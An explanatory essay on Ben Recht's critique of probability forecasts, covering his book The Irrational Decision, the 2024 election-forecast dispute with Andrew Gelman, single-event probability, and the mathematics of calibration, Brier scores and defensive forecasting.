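# Ben Recht's critique of AI forecasting, timelines and prediction markets

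## Who Ben Recht is and what he objects to

Ben Recht is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a critic of probability forecasts, which state how likely an event is as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. Forecasters publish these numbers for elections, wars and the arrival of human-level AI, and bettors trade on them. Recht thinks people read far too much into them. He has argued this on his blog, arg min, in technical papers and in magazine essays. His book *The Irrational Decision* (Princeton University Press, March 2026) places this criticism in a longer history of how people came to equate good decisions with calculation.

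Recht himself works on the mathematics behind machine learning. According to the author note to *The Irrational Decision*, he is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences who had co-written two technical books: *Optimization for Data Analysis*, with Stephen J. Wright, and *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, with Moritz Hardt, on the foundations of machine learning. In a September 2024 interview, Reboot's *Probability at the End of the Information Age*, he described his whole career as applied engineering mathematics: optimization, statistics, signal processing and control theory (the mathematics of steering a system by feedback). He studied mathematics at the University of Chicago in the same year as Nate Silver, the election forecaster he later criticized. They never met, though only about 30 people graduated in the subject. Recht returned to philosophy and history in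 his work around 2019.

Recht uses much of his blog, arg min, to teach. He spent the summer of 2024 blogging about recorded lectures by the psychologist Paul Meehl, and in spring 2026 he live-blogged his own graduate seminar. His more formal writing on statistics and prediction includes *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025) and a survey with Juan Carlos Perdomo. He also likes to argue. When he and Leif Weatherby wrote that election forecasters "gave up" in 2024, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the charge naive in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025).

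### The complaint

Recht's complaint, pieced together from several of these texts, is roughly that nobody can say clearly what the probability of a single future event means. He objects that people treat the number as knowledge anyway, and assume that a forecaster with a good record understands how the world works. A good record is weaker evidence of this than it looks because, as Recht writes in *Calibrated Games* (2026), "you can make excellent forecasts by simple, strategic accounting." He advises readers to remember that "cooking the books isn't the same as clairvoyance" the next time they come across somebody's prediction-market winnings.

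That bundles together a claim about the number, a claim about the score, and a claim about what people do with both.

Recht told Reboot that "probabilistic" is a loaded word. It can simply mean that the future is unknown, which he accepts. It can also mean that some coin-flipping process generates reality, or it can be a statement about causes, and people slide between these senses. He was more critical of the definition Nate Silver adopts in *On the Edge*, that a probability is the odds at which a person would bet. Recht said he had always found that philosophy incomprehensible as a way to construct beliefs.

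He and a co-author lay out the betting view in *The Bookmaker*, a hostile review of Silver's book published in The Point in August 2024. They trace the view to the twentieth-century mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and illustrate it with the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose you are offered a bet in which you gain $500 if Donald Trump wins and lose $100 if he doesn't. Its expected value is the winnings times the probability of winning, minus the loss times the probability of losing. At the Huffington Post's forecast of about 2% for Trump, that is 0.02 × $500 − 0.98 × $100, a loss of $88. At Silver's 29%, it is 0.29 × $500 − 0.71 × $100, a gain of $74. So Silver can say that his forecast was the better one to bet on. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain where the 29% came from or what could have shown it to be wrong.

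The claim about scores is mathematical, so a proof can settle how far it applies. Anyone who judges a forecaster applies a scoring rule after the outcomes are known, and a forecaster who knows the rule in advance can choose forecasts that score well under it. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys algorithms that do this by choosing each forecast to cancel past errors, without modeling what causes the outcomes.

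Recht's claim about how forecasts are used is social criticism. In The Point, he and his co-author write that Silver's readers wanted reassurance, and that a precise number "makes it feel like the unknown is rendered known." They also argue that if everyone bets on everything, only the house profits reliably. They point to Silver's job with Polymarket, a prediction market, as a conflict of interest, and to the roughly 2.5 million American adults with a gambling addiction. They have figures for the addiction, but their account of what Silver's readers wanted is only their own interpretation, which is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

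The three claims are independent. Someone could think it makes sense to assign a probability to a single election and still accept that a forecaster can game a score. Proving that scores can be gamed also wouldn't show whether election forecasts soothe people or make them anxious.

### The terms, on five days of weather

Two invented forecasters, Ann and Bob, each give a probability of rain for five days. Rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0.

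| Day | Outcome | Ann's forecast | Ann's squared error | Bob's forecast | Bob's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Thursday | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Friday | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.24** | | **0.054** |

The bottom row holds their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

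B = (1/n) Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²

where pₜ is the forecast for day t, yₜ is the outcome and n is the number of days. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and a shrug of 50% every day scores 0.25. Bob did very well. Ann barely beat the shrug.

Forecasts are well calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Ann looks perfectly calibrated, because she said 60% on all five days and it rained on three of them. Bob used each number only once, so checking his calibration means pooling his forecasts. On the three days when he gave 70% to 90% (80% on average), it rained every time, and on the two days when he gave 20% or 30% (25% on average), it never did. His pooled forecasts therefore miss the frequencies by 20 and 25 points. Five days are far too few to conclude that Bob is poorly calibrated,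 but the example shows that a forecaster can have better calibration and a worse Brier score. Ann could have achieved her perfect calibration by knowing only that it rains three days in five, and nothing about which days.

Regret is how much worse a forecaster scored than the rule that turned out to be best in a chosen comparison class of fixed rules. If each rule is to repeat one number all week, the best number was 0.6, with a Brier score of 0.24. Ann's average regret is therefore zero, and someone who said 50% every day would have a regret of 0.01. Bob beat the benchmark by 0.186, so his regret is negative. How impressive a regret of zero is depends on the comparison class.

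Rain recurs, so we can count how often it falls. A one-off event, such as a particular election, has no agreed set of repetitions from which to count a frequency. The Brier formula still produces a number for it. When Trump won in 2016, Silver's 29% forecast had a squared error of 0.504 and the Huffington Post's 2% had an error of 0.960, both worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But one event can't establish which of them had the better method.

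A superforecaster is a person selected for top scores in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments or their successors. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that forecasting has grown within a few years from an obscure academic subfield into a multibillion-dollar industry, and that AI forecasters are nearly as accurate as the best humans.

The industry consists of prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts that pay out if an event happens. People often read a contract's price as a probability. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins and trades at 63 cents, they take the candidate's chance of winning to be 63%. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* traces the hopes behind these markets to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices pool knowledge scattered among many people better than any central planner could. In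 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using them to judge whether policies deliver what they promise, and in 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and others signed a statement supporting them.

An AGI timeline is a predicted date, or a spread of probability over dates, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. One example is "a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040." AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if ever, so a timeline is a forecast of a one-off event.

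### *The Irrational Decision*

Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* traces the desire to put a probability on everything to the 1940s, when mathematicians set out to design computers that would act as ideal rational agents under uncertainty. They settled on a definition of rationality in which, in the words of the publisher's description on Topping Books' page, "every decision is a statistical question of risk." A person who decides this way lists the options, puts a probability and a value on each possible outcome, and takes the option with the best average. The method requires probabilities, which forecasters supply.

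Adhemar Bultheel (2026), reviewing the book for the Mathematical Association of America, names optimization, game theory, randomized experiments and statistical prediction as four techniques that computers made practical at scale. An early demonstration of optimization was the search for the cheapest diet that would adequately feed an American. A team using George Dantzig's method took 120 person-days to solve one version by hand, and Dantzig could cite that labor when he argued for money to build digital computers. The resulting diet of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans cost less than $40 a year.

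"You wouldn't call that a diet," Recht said of the calculated diet in an interview, BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*. The calculation was sound, but nobody had managed to write down everything people want from food. The same approach worked extremely well elsewhere. Engineers used optimization to lay out microchips, including the Intel 386, and better chips then ran bigger optimizations. In the reviewer's retelling in Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, algorithms and hardware kept improving while researchers tried them on more kinds of problems, from games to drug trials to reading handwritten characters.

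Psychologists used the mathematics as a standard for judging people's decisions. According to Bultheel, the book contrasts Kahneman's school, which catalogued how people depart from that standard and recommended checklists and rules as protection, with that of Gary Klein, who studied how people make decisions in practice. The story ends with Silver and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who recommend probabilistic thinking as a way to live.

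Recht accepts mathematical decision-making for some problems and offers a test for when it fits. Jeremy Kun, a programmer and writer on mathematics, reviewed the book in April 2026 and condensed its several versions of the test into three conditions. The objective has to be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time. The people with a stake in the result have to agree that a mathematical solution is good enough for practical purposes, even if it misses some things. And someone has to be able to state the problem as an optimization. Where these conditions fail, Recht wants people to rely on moral values and hard-to-formalize expertise, and in every case he wants people to keep the power to change the rules. The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, in a favorable review, quotes the book's summary of its position: "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." In an interview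 with the BCG Henderson Institute, Recht draws a similar line between closed, controlled systems such as chip design and the messier settings of most real decisions.

The reviewers don't report the book applying this test to forecasting, but a forecasting tournament would easily pass it. The Brier score is clear and measurable, the organizers set it beforehand, and the entrants accept it by entering. A government deciding how to prepare for AGI would probably fail the test, because the people affected don't agree on what a good outcome would be. Forecasts that score very well in a tournament can therefore inform a decision that no calculation can settle.

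Kun agrees with most of the argument but has mixed feelings about it, partly because he doubts the test itself. He works on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Their goals (correctness, speed, memory, power) are clear and measurable, yet compiler writers rely on rules of thumb because optimizing the whole program at once would take too long. So the method can be impractical even for a problem that meets Recht's conditions, which look necessary at best.

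Kun's main criticism is that the book has little to do with computers, despite the subtitle *How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*. Its targets include behavioral economics, cancer screening, school closures during COVID-19 and the rigid use of significance tests in medicine, and Kun thinks all the failures could have happened with pencil and paper. Even one of Recht's success stories, the scheme that matches new American doctors to hospitals, ran for almost 50 years without computers, until 1997. The book hardly mentions cases where software does decide about people, such as predictions of who will reoffend. Reboot's reviewer considers this focus a strength, because Recht is criticizing the ideology that produced the machines. (Reboot has a close tie to Recht, who supervises the doctoral work of one of its editors.) Kun's objection does little to weaken the critique of forecasting,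 since forecasters can game a score without a computer.

Kun's other, more serious objection is that Recht suggests there are ways of knowing besides the ones mainstream science recognizes, but never spells out what they are or where they have worked. Anyone told to distrust a probability forecast will want to know what to use instead. Recht's chapter on Klein at least points to skilled judgment as an alternative to calculation, and on arg min he has written at length about how researchers discovered vitamins before the formal statistics of trials existed. He explained there that he had once meant the vitamin story to be a core part of the book, but it happened too long before computers to fit. Kun thinks he should have kept it in and dropped the board games.

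When an interviewer at Reboot asked Recht in 2024 how he decides that a question is not worth formalizing any further, he acknowledged that he had no good heuristic and said that he now wanted one.

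## Whether a one-off event has a probability

Recht's doubt about single events amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. A probability is secure when it comes from a random mechanism or a random sample.
2. A one-off event belongs to no agreed class of repetitions, so nobody can count a frequency for it.
3. No single outcome refutes a forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

If all three hold, the 29% that Silver gave Trump in 2016 had no sound basis, and no result could have shown it to be wrong. Only the premise about random mechanisms is close to anything Recht has written, and he was writing about statistics in general. The other two are reconstructions of what his complaint requires. In *Calibrated Games* he says that we can judge a prediction only after the event, but that is a weaker claim than that one event can't refute a prediction.

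### Where the randomness comes from

In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, Recht separates rules that people fix before they collect data from conclusions they draw about the world afterwards. His main example of a rule comes from drug trials. Researchers assign n patients to the drug or a placebo at random, and agree beforehand to approve the drug if the correlation between receiving it and recovering is at least t/√n. With 400 patients and the conventional t of 1.96, the threshold is 0.098. If the drug does nothing, random assignment typically produces a correlation of about 0.05 in one direction or the other, so a useless drug will rarely reach the threshold. The researchers can know this without a theory of the disease because they randomized the patients themselves.

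Recht says that conclusions about whether a theory is true have no such backing. The probabilities of scientific theories "live in our heads," and he knows of no clean numerical procedure for updating them.

Recht doesn't demand repetition, though. A trial may run only once, and he accepts that nobody can check whether its confidence interval (a range computed by a method that captures the true value with a stated probability) contains the true value. He still considers the method's guarantee sound because someone designed the randomness. An election has no designed randomness, so anyone who wants an objective probability for it has to use the frequency of similar events, and the premise about repetitions applies at that step.

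That premise long predates Recht. Richard von Mises, who developed the frequency theory of probability, held that a probability is the frequency of some feature in a long series of repeatable events. *The Limits of Numerical Probability* reports that he called it "utter nonsense" to speak of the probability that a particular Mr. X will die next year. His brother, the economist Ludwig von Mises, gives the example of a sick patient in *Human Action*. The odds of recovery based on all past cases of the illness are 7 to 3, but the doctor says 9 to 1 because he compares the patient with others who are young and vigorous. The patient's probability of recovery thus depends on the class he is put in. Ludwig von Mises thought any reference to frequency was inappropriate for human actions such as elections, since each is unique.

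The problem is worse for the 2024 election than for the patient. The election belongs to the class of all presidential elections, to the much smaller class in which the sitting president withdrew, and to the class in which the final polls were about level. These classes give different frequencies, and some have hardly any members.

But tomorrow's weather is unique too, and a meteorologist also has to decide which past days resemble it. The meteorologist has the advantage of discovering a bad choice within weeks, when it rains on too many of the "20%" days. So the difference between rain and elections is one of degree. Recht accepts the use of statistical rules where cases recur. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits Paul Meehl's comparison of such rules with clinicians' judgment, and concludes that the rules are more accurate "almost by definition"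 when there are few possible outcomes and a machine can read the data.

### The 2024 election

Recht and Weatherby wrote their post after Trump had beaten Kamala Harris in every swing state. It began, "2024 was the year the election forecasters gave up." On the eve of the vote, the New York Times polling average had the candidates within a point in six swing states and Harris ahead by 49 to 48 nationally. Real Clear Politics had them level at 48.5, and Silver put the chances at exactly 50-50. They wrote, "Whatever happened, it was supposed to be razor thin." They called polling "a special kind of obfuscated punditry" and said low response rates and statistical corrections had made it useless. Gelman, who had worked on the Economist's forecast, replied twice in 2025, the second time in *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction*.

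He objected first to "gave up." A bookmaker who offers even odds on two well-matched teams hasn't given up, and neither has the National Weather Service when it announces a 50% chance of rain. This is correct but incomplete. A forecaster who said 50% for Pennsylvania was telling people that the state was in play, though saying 50% for Wyoming would have been giving up. But *Polling averages and political forecasts*, posted on Gelman's blog in July 2024, had already said that 50-50 is roughly where a forecast should be if you don't know what might happen. The same number can mean that a lot of evidence is evenly balanced or that there is little evidence. Readers need the rest of the forecast, above all the range of vote shares, to tell which.

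Some forecasters did give odds other than 50-50. *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race*, from the social science data archive ICPSR, describes an academic model that used state economic data and presidential approval. It gave Harris only a 25% chance 100 days before the vote. Trump's victory is hardly any evidence that this model was better than Silver's, since that result was only 1.5 times as likely on a 75% forecast as on a 50% forecast.

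Recht and Weatherby were wrong about "razor thin." Even odds of winning don't imply a narrow result, and the forecasters had said so before the vote. G. Elliott Morris, who then ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote that if the polling error of 2020 repeated itself, Trump would win all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes, as he did. If the polls instead overestimated Trump's margin by four points everywhere, Harris would win all seven and 319 electoral votes. A sweep was a serious possibility because polling errors tend to go the same way in every state. If the seven states had been independent coin flips, the chance of a sweep by either candidate would have been 1 in 64.

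A weakness of Gelman's defense is that a forecast allowing for a sweep by either side, and everything in between, is very hard to discredit. It did exclude something, since nobody gave either candidate much chance of winning 400 electoral votes, but few people expected that anyway.

The polls themselves did reasonably well. Gelman says Harris had 51% or 52% of the two-party vote in the polls and received between 49% and 50% in the election. Her final share was 49.19%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*, so the polls were off by two or three points. The averages that Recht and Weatherby picked out were closer. A 49–48 split gives Harris 50.5% of the two-party vote, which is 1.3 points too high, and a tie is 0.8 points too high. Gelman considers an error of about three points normal, and impressive given how hard voters are to reach.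 An error that size matters only because recent elections have been so close.

That leaves "useless," which depends on the premise about random sampling. In the comments under the post, Recht wrote, "If you can't randomly sample, you shouldn't survey." Gelman answered that this would rule out practically every survey of human beings ever done, since people can always refuse to take part. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) also rejects random sampling as the test of a good survey, though Enns and Marshall work for a firm that sells surveys both with and without it.

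*All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026) offers more awkward evidence. After an August primary, Morris re-weighted a pollster's interviews to match the people who usually turn out for such a vote, and the error on the margin fell from about 24 points to about 10. Adjustment can therefore be useful, since it removed more than half of the error. But the result also varied by about 14 points depending on how an analyst weighted the same interviews, which is close to what Recht and Weatherby meant by punditry.

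So Recht's rule is too strict as a test of whether a survey is worth doing. He is right that without random sampling, the published margin of error has no mathematical guarantee. Pollsters have to rely on their record instead, and Gelman's rule of thumb from that record is that the true margin is roughly double the stated one. Gelman also agrees with Recht that polls are badly overhyped, and thinks economic and political conditions alone give a forecaster most of the information needed.

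### How many elections it would take

Pollsters have a long record because there are so many polls, but a forecaster who gives a candidate's probability of winning the presidency gets one result every four years.

Suppose one forecaster always gives the favorite a 60% chance and another always says 75%, and that 75% is right. When a favorite wins, the result was 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 times as likely on the better forecast. When a favorite loses, it was 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 times as likely on the worse one. One election therefore settles almost nothing, and a quarter of the time it points the wrong way. To add up the evidence over many elections, take logarithms. The average gain per election is

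0.75 × ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.40) ≈ 0.05.

The combined evidence reaches 20 to 1 when the logarithms add up to ln 20, or about 3. That takes 3/0.05 = 60 elections on average, or 240 years. Even then, there is roughly a one in ten chance that favorites will have lost often enough to give the worse forecaster the better record.

The calculation also shows that the premise about refutation is weakest for extreme forecasts. No single outcome can strictly refute a forecast between 0 and 1, but one outcome can count heavily against an extreme forecast. Trump's win in 2016 was 14.5 times as likely on Silver's 29% as on the Huffington Post's 2%. A reader who fitted Gelman's own 2020 model to past elections found that state results it gave a probability of 0.001 had occurred, and Gelman replied in *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts* (2020) that he could believe it. A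 handful of such results is enough to discredit a model. The premise therefore applies mainly to forecasts in the middle of the range, where forecasts of close elections tend to be.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, did a related calculation of how many elections must pass before a skilled forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more winners than a pundit who flips a coin. They assumed that skill never changes and that elections are independent, which makes the forecaster's task easier than it really is.

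| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had correctly called three of the previous four elections, so it belongs in the 75% row. Two serious forecasters are much harder to tell apart than a forecaster and a coin flip. If the favorite truly wins 89% of the time, a forecaster who always says 89% needs 204 years to reliably beat one who always says 75%, and 2,588 years to beat one who always says 85%.

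Each election also produces results in fifty states, which might seem to multiply the evidence by fifty. Grimmer and colleagues explain why it doesn't. Let N be the number of states, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single hit or miss, and ρ the correlation between hits in different states in the same year. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

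Adding states shrinks the first term but does not change the second. With fifty states and a correlation of 0.2, one election provides less information than five independent contests would. They also ran simulations in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly correct, and scored its rivals state by state with the Brier score. It took 14 elections (56 years) to distinguish the true model from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast, and 22 elections (88 years) to distinguish it from prices on the prediction market PredictIt.

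Gelman had replied to this paper in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*. He accepts the mathematics but thinks that counting only wins and losses throws away most of the information, because forecasters also predict vote shares, nationally and in each state. In an invented example, one forecaster expects a candidate to get 54% of the vote and another expects 51%, each with a standard error of two points, and the candidate gets 54%. Judged on the vote share, the evidence favors the first forecaster by about 3 to 1. If we know only that the candidate won, the ratio is 1.4 to 1. Gelman adds that a coin-flipper would have looked ridiculous in 1984 or 1996, when the economy and other conditions known before the campaign pointed clearly to the winner. Morris, whom he consulted, said that a monkey doesn't know Wyoming will vote Republican.

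The political scientists answered that even a forecaster who was right 85% of the time, starting in 1980, would not be distinguishable from a coin flip until 2028. That answer repeats the win-or-lose scoring Gelman had objected to, and he is right on this point. But beating a coin flip takes very little skill, and Gelman agrees with the political scientists that reasonable forecasts can't be ranked on results, because there are too few elections and both the models and the conditions keep changing. Past results therefore can't tell someone whether to trust Silver or the Economist. Vote shares don't test the win probability directly either, because a forecaster can predict the share well and still misjudge how often a two-point lead turns into a defeat.

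### Probability as belief

The main philosophical reply to Recht is that an event can have a probability without being repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that people speak of the probability of an election result, of rain and of a radium atom decaying, and that it isn't obvious what these statements mean. Ramsey and de Finetti held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets the person will accept. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket for 29 cents that pays $1 if Trump wins, your probability that he wins is 29%, even though the election happens only once.

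A person can avoid a sure loss only if these prices obey the laws of probability. Someone willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on Trump and 60 cents for one on Harris, for example, would spend $1.20 on a pair that pays $1, and lose 20 cents whichever of them wins. So a probability for a one-off event has a clear meaning even without an agreed class of repetitions.

But the betting rules barely limit which number a forecaster can pick. The Huffington Post's 2% for Trump and 98% against satisfy them just as well as Silver's 29% and 71%. Recht probably has this problem in mind when he calls the betting view incomprehensible as a way to construct beliefs.

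Statisticians who use such numbers also disagree about how closely to tie them to betting. In an exchange on Gelman's blog, *Forecast betting odds* (2020), Dhruv Madeka, who had worked on Bloomberg's 2016 model, said that betting was the only sensible interpretation he could see for a single-event forecast. Gelman replied that betting was one model of probability among others. He said he would use his forecast if he bet, but that a forecaster doesn't have to bet, just as a chef can make good food without being hungry. His model then gave Joe Biden an 88% chance, which he cut to 80% to allow for a change of candidate, while odds on the betting exchange Betfair implied 53%. A $1,000 bet would have made a profit of $840 if Biden won, so at 80% its expected value was 0.80 × $840 − 0.20 × $1,000 = $472. Gelman admitted that the gap might mean the bettors knew more than he did.

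Madeka also described a way to test a forecast before election day. Suppose a forecaster gives Trump 20% now and 40% in two months, and will bet at those odds both times. You stake $1 on Trump now to win $4, and later stake $3 against him to win $2. You end up $1 ahead whoever wins. This works only if you can foresee the move, since a fall to 10% would have left you worse off. But a forecast that swings predictably is open to this trade, and daily forecasts over a long campaign give you many chances to look for such swings. So a one-off forecast is easier to criticize than the premise about refutation suggests. However, the test detects inconsistency rather than error, so a forecaster who says 50% every day until the vote will pass it.

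Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* also makes a practical case for the numbers. Space agencies would want to act differently if the chance of reaching Mars were 5% rather than 25%, and "unlikely" covers both. This is a good reason to state a belief as a number, but it doesn't show that anybody can tell a 5% chance of reaching Mars from a 25% one. Recht accepts probabilities as inputs to an agreed rule. In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, he describes a medical policy that determines who gets a drug by combining how common a disease is, how accurate the test is and how bad the errors are. The first two of those numbers, though, come from counting patients.

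So Recht's argument fails if it is meant to show that a one-off event has no probability, but it is much stronger as an objection to the authority people give to the number. Silver's 29% was a coherent belief, which he was entitled to publish and bet on. But even if 29% was exactly right, it would take about 370 elections like that one, or nearly 1,500 years, to gather 20-to-1 evidence that it was better than 35%. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues warn that when calibration is this hard to check, a forecaster's incentives can affect how much uncertainty the forecast shows.

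Forecasters can get around the shortage of elections by pooling them with different kinds of events, such as wars and court rulings, and checking their calibration across all of them. This supplies the missing repetitions, except for the arrival of AGI, which can't add to anyone's record until it happens. But a forecaster can also earn a good pooled record through the defensive forecasting that Perdomo and Recht survey.

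## What a good forecasting score proves

In *Calibrated Games*, a post from his spring 2026 seminar, Recht recasts forecasting as a game between two players. Each round has four steps:

1. Both players see some information xₜ, such as this morning's weather map.
2. The forecaster announces a probability pₜ.
3. The opponent reveals the outcome yₜ, which is 1 or 0.
4. The forecaster receives a score that depends on those three things, under a rule both players knew from the start.

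The opponent tries to make the forecaster's total as low as possible. Real weather doesn't work against the forecaster, and in *You Play to Win the Game* (2026) Recht calls the choice of how powerful to make the opponent "a subjective decision." Forecasting theory assumes a hostile opponent because a guarantee that holds against one also holds for rain, free throws and elections, whatever causes them.

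Recht acknowledges that no forecaster can guarantee a good Brier score in this game. Whatever probability the forecaster gives, the opponent can choose the outcome farther from it, for a squared error of at least 0.25. Saying 50% every time guarantees exactly 0.25, which is the best any method can guarantee. So when Recht says that simple accounting produces excellent forecasts, "excellent" has to mean good calibration or low regret, rather than a good Brier score.

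### Forecasting by keeping accounts

Suppose the judge asks only that the average forecast match the frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total of past errors, each of them the outcome minus the forecast. If the total is positive, the forecasts have been too low, so the next one is 1. If it is negative, the next one is 0. If it is zero, the next one is 0.5. Here is what happens when it rains every other day:

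| Day | Total error so far | Forecast | Outcome | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

After the first day the total is always +0.5 or −0.5, whatever the weather. At +0.5 the forecast is 1, so the next error can only be 0 or −1, and the total either stays at +0.5 or falls to −0.5. The reverse holds at −0.5. So after 100 days the average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency of rain, even though every forecast after the first was completely wrong and the Brier score is above 0.99.

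This is a slight variant of the opening example in Perdomo and Recht, where the forecaster starts at 0. They point out that the rule amounts to repeating the last outcome. That is true if the forecast is 0 when the total is zero, but the rule as they print it gives 1 in that case. The guarantee follows from the arithmetic and doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past, even though the rule repeats yesterday's weather.

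### Passing many tests at once

A judge can ask for much more than a matching average. Recht puts these demands into a common form, generalized calibration. The judge draws up a list of test functions f, and for each of them this average has to be close to zero:

E_f = (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)

where T is the number of rounds. Different test functions check for different faults:

| Test function f | What a small E_f means |
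|---|---|
| Always 1 | The average forecast matches the overall frequency |
| 1 when the forecast is 70%, otherwise 0 | About 70% of the events given 70% happen |
| 1 for one player's free throws, otherwise 0 | The forecasts match that player's success rate |
| q − p | The Brier score is not much worse than that of saying q every time |

The last row is less obvious than the others. For any single round,

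(y − p)² − (y − q)² = 2(q − p)(y − p) − (q − p)².

The left side is how much worse the forecaster did than a constant forecast of q. The final term can only reduce it, so on average the forecaster does worse by at most 2E_f. If E_f is small for every q, regret against the best constant forecast is small too. Recht reports that he and Perdomo could reduce every metric people use to evaluate forecasting skill to some form of generalized calibration.

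The forecaster passes all the tests together by keeping one running total Vᵢ for each test function fᵢ, adding fᵢ × (outcome − forecast) after every round. Before the next forecast, the forecaster computes, for any candidate p,

S(p) = Σ fᵢ(xₜ, p) Vᵢ

and then applies the following rule:

- If S(1) is zero or more, forecast 1.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, forecast 0.
- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if it is continuous it crosses zero somewhere between. Find that point by repeated halving and forecast it.

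In every case (y − p)S(p) is zero or negative, whether y turns out to be 0 or 1. That is enough to stop the errors from building up. Let L² be the sum of the squares of all the running totals. One round changes it to

L² + 2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)² Σ fᵢ².

The forecaster ensures the middle term isn't positive. The last term is at most M², where M² is the largest value Σ fᵢ² can take. So L² grows by at most M² per round, L is at most M√T after T rounds, and no average E_f can exceed M/√T. With M = 1, that bound is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

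Geometrically, the running totals mark a position. The forecaster picks each step so that it goes either at a right angle to the line back to the start or partly back toward the start, so the position can't get far from where it began.

The method comes from *Defensive forecasting* (2005), by Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer. One of Vovk's versions adapts Andrey Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers, which says that the average of many random draws settles near its expected value. The middle term in Kolmogorov's proof averages to zero because the draws are random, but a defensive forecaster chooses "probabilities" that make the term harmless, so nothing needs to be random.

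Ordinary calibration also requires the forecaster to randomize, because its test functions jump between 0 and 1, so S can change sign without ever equaling zero. An opponent can ruin the calibration of anyone who forecasts by a fixed rule by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. In a 1998 paper, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around this by having the forecaster pick the number partly at random, with the opponent having to choose the weather before seeing it. Perdomo and Recht similarly compute a smooth forecast and round it at random. If forecasts come in steps of ten points, for example, 73% becomes 70% seven times in ten and 80% the other three.

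### From bookkeeping to insight

When Recht presented this in class, he got puzzled looks, "as if I was playing clever card tricks." He writes that forecasting is "often just playing clever tricks for fun and profit," which comes close to saying that a good score shows no insight if bookkeeping can earn it. He doesn't state that as a general rule, and whether it holds depends on the score.

Recht's critique holds completely for some scores. Suppose a forecaster has to name, each day, a level that a river will stay below 90% of the time. The forecaster can meet that target without looking at the river, by naming a kilometer on nine days out of ten and a point beneath the riverbed on the tenth. Judges who check only coverage, the share of days the river stays below the named level, therefore learn nothing about the forecaster. Perdomo and Recht prove that an algorithm of this kind meets the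 target almost exactly, and call it perhaps their most perplexing example.

Calibration alone is nearly as weak. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate it from the part of the Brier score that reflects expertise. Take all the days on which a forecaster said p, and suppose it rained on a fraction q of them. The average squared error on those days is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The average of the first term over all the forecasts is the calibration score, which is large when the forecaster's probabilities don't match how often it rained. The average of the second term is the refinement score, which is large when wet and dry days are mixed under the same forecast. The Brier score is the sum of the two.

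Foster and Hart use the same alternating weather as their example. The first three forecasters below are theirs, and the fourth is the bookkeeper from the earlier table, with the first day left out.

| Forecaster | Wet days | Dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the pattern | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the pattern but hedges | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
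| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Repeats yesterday's weather | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

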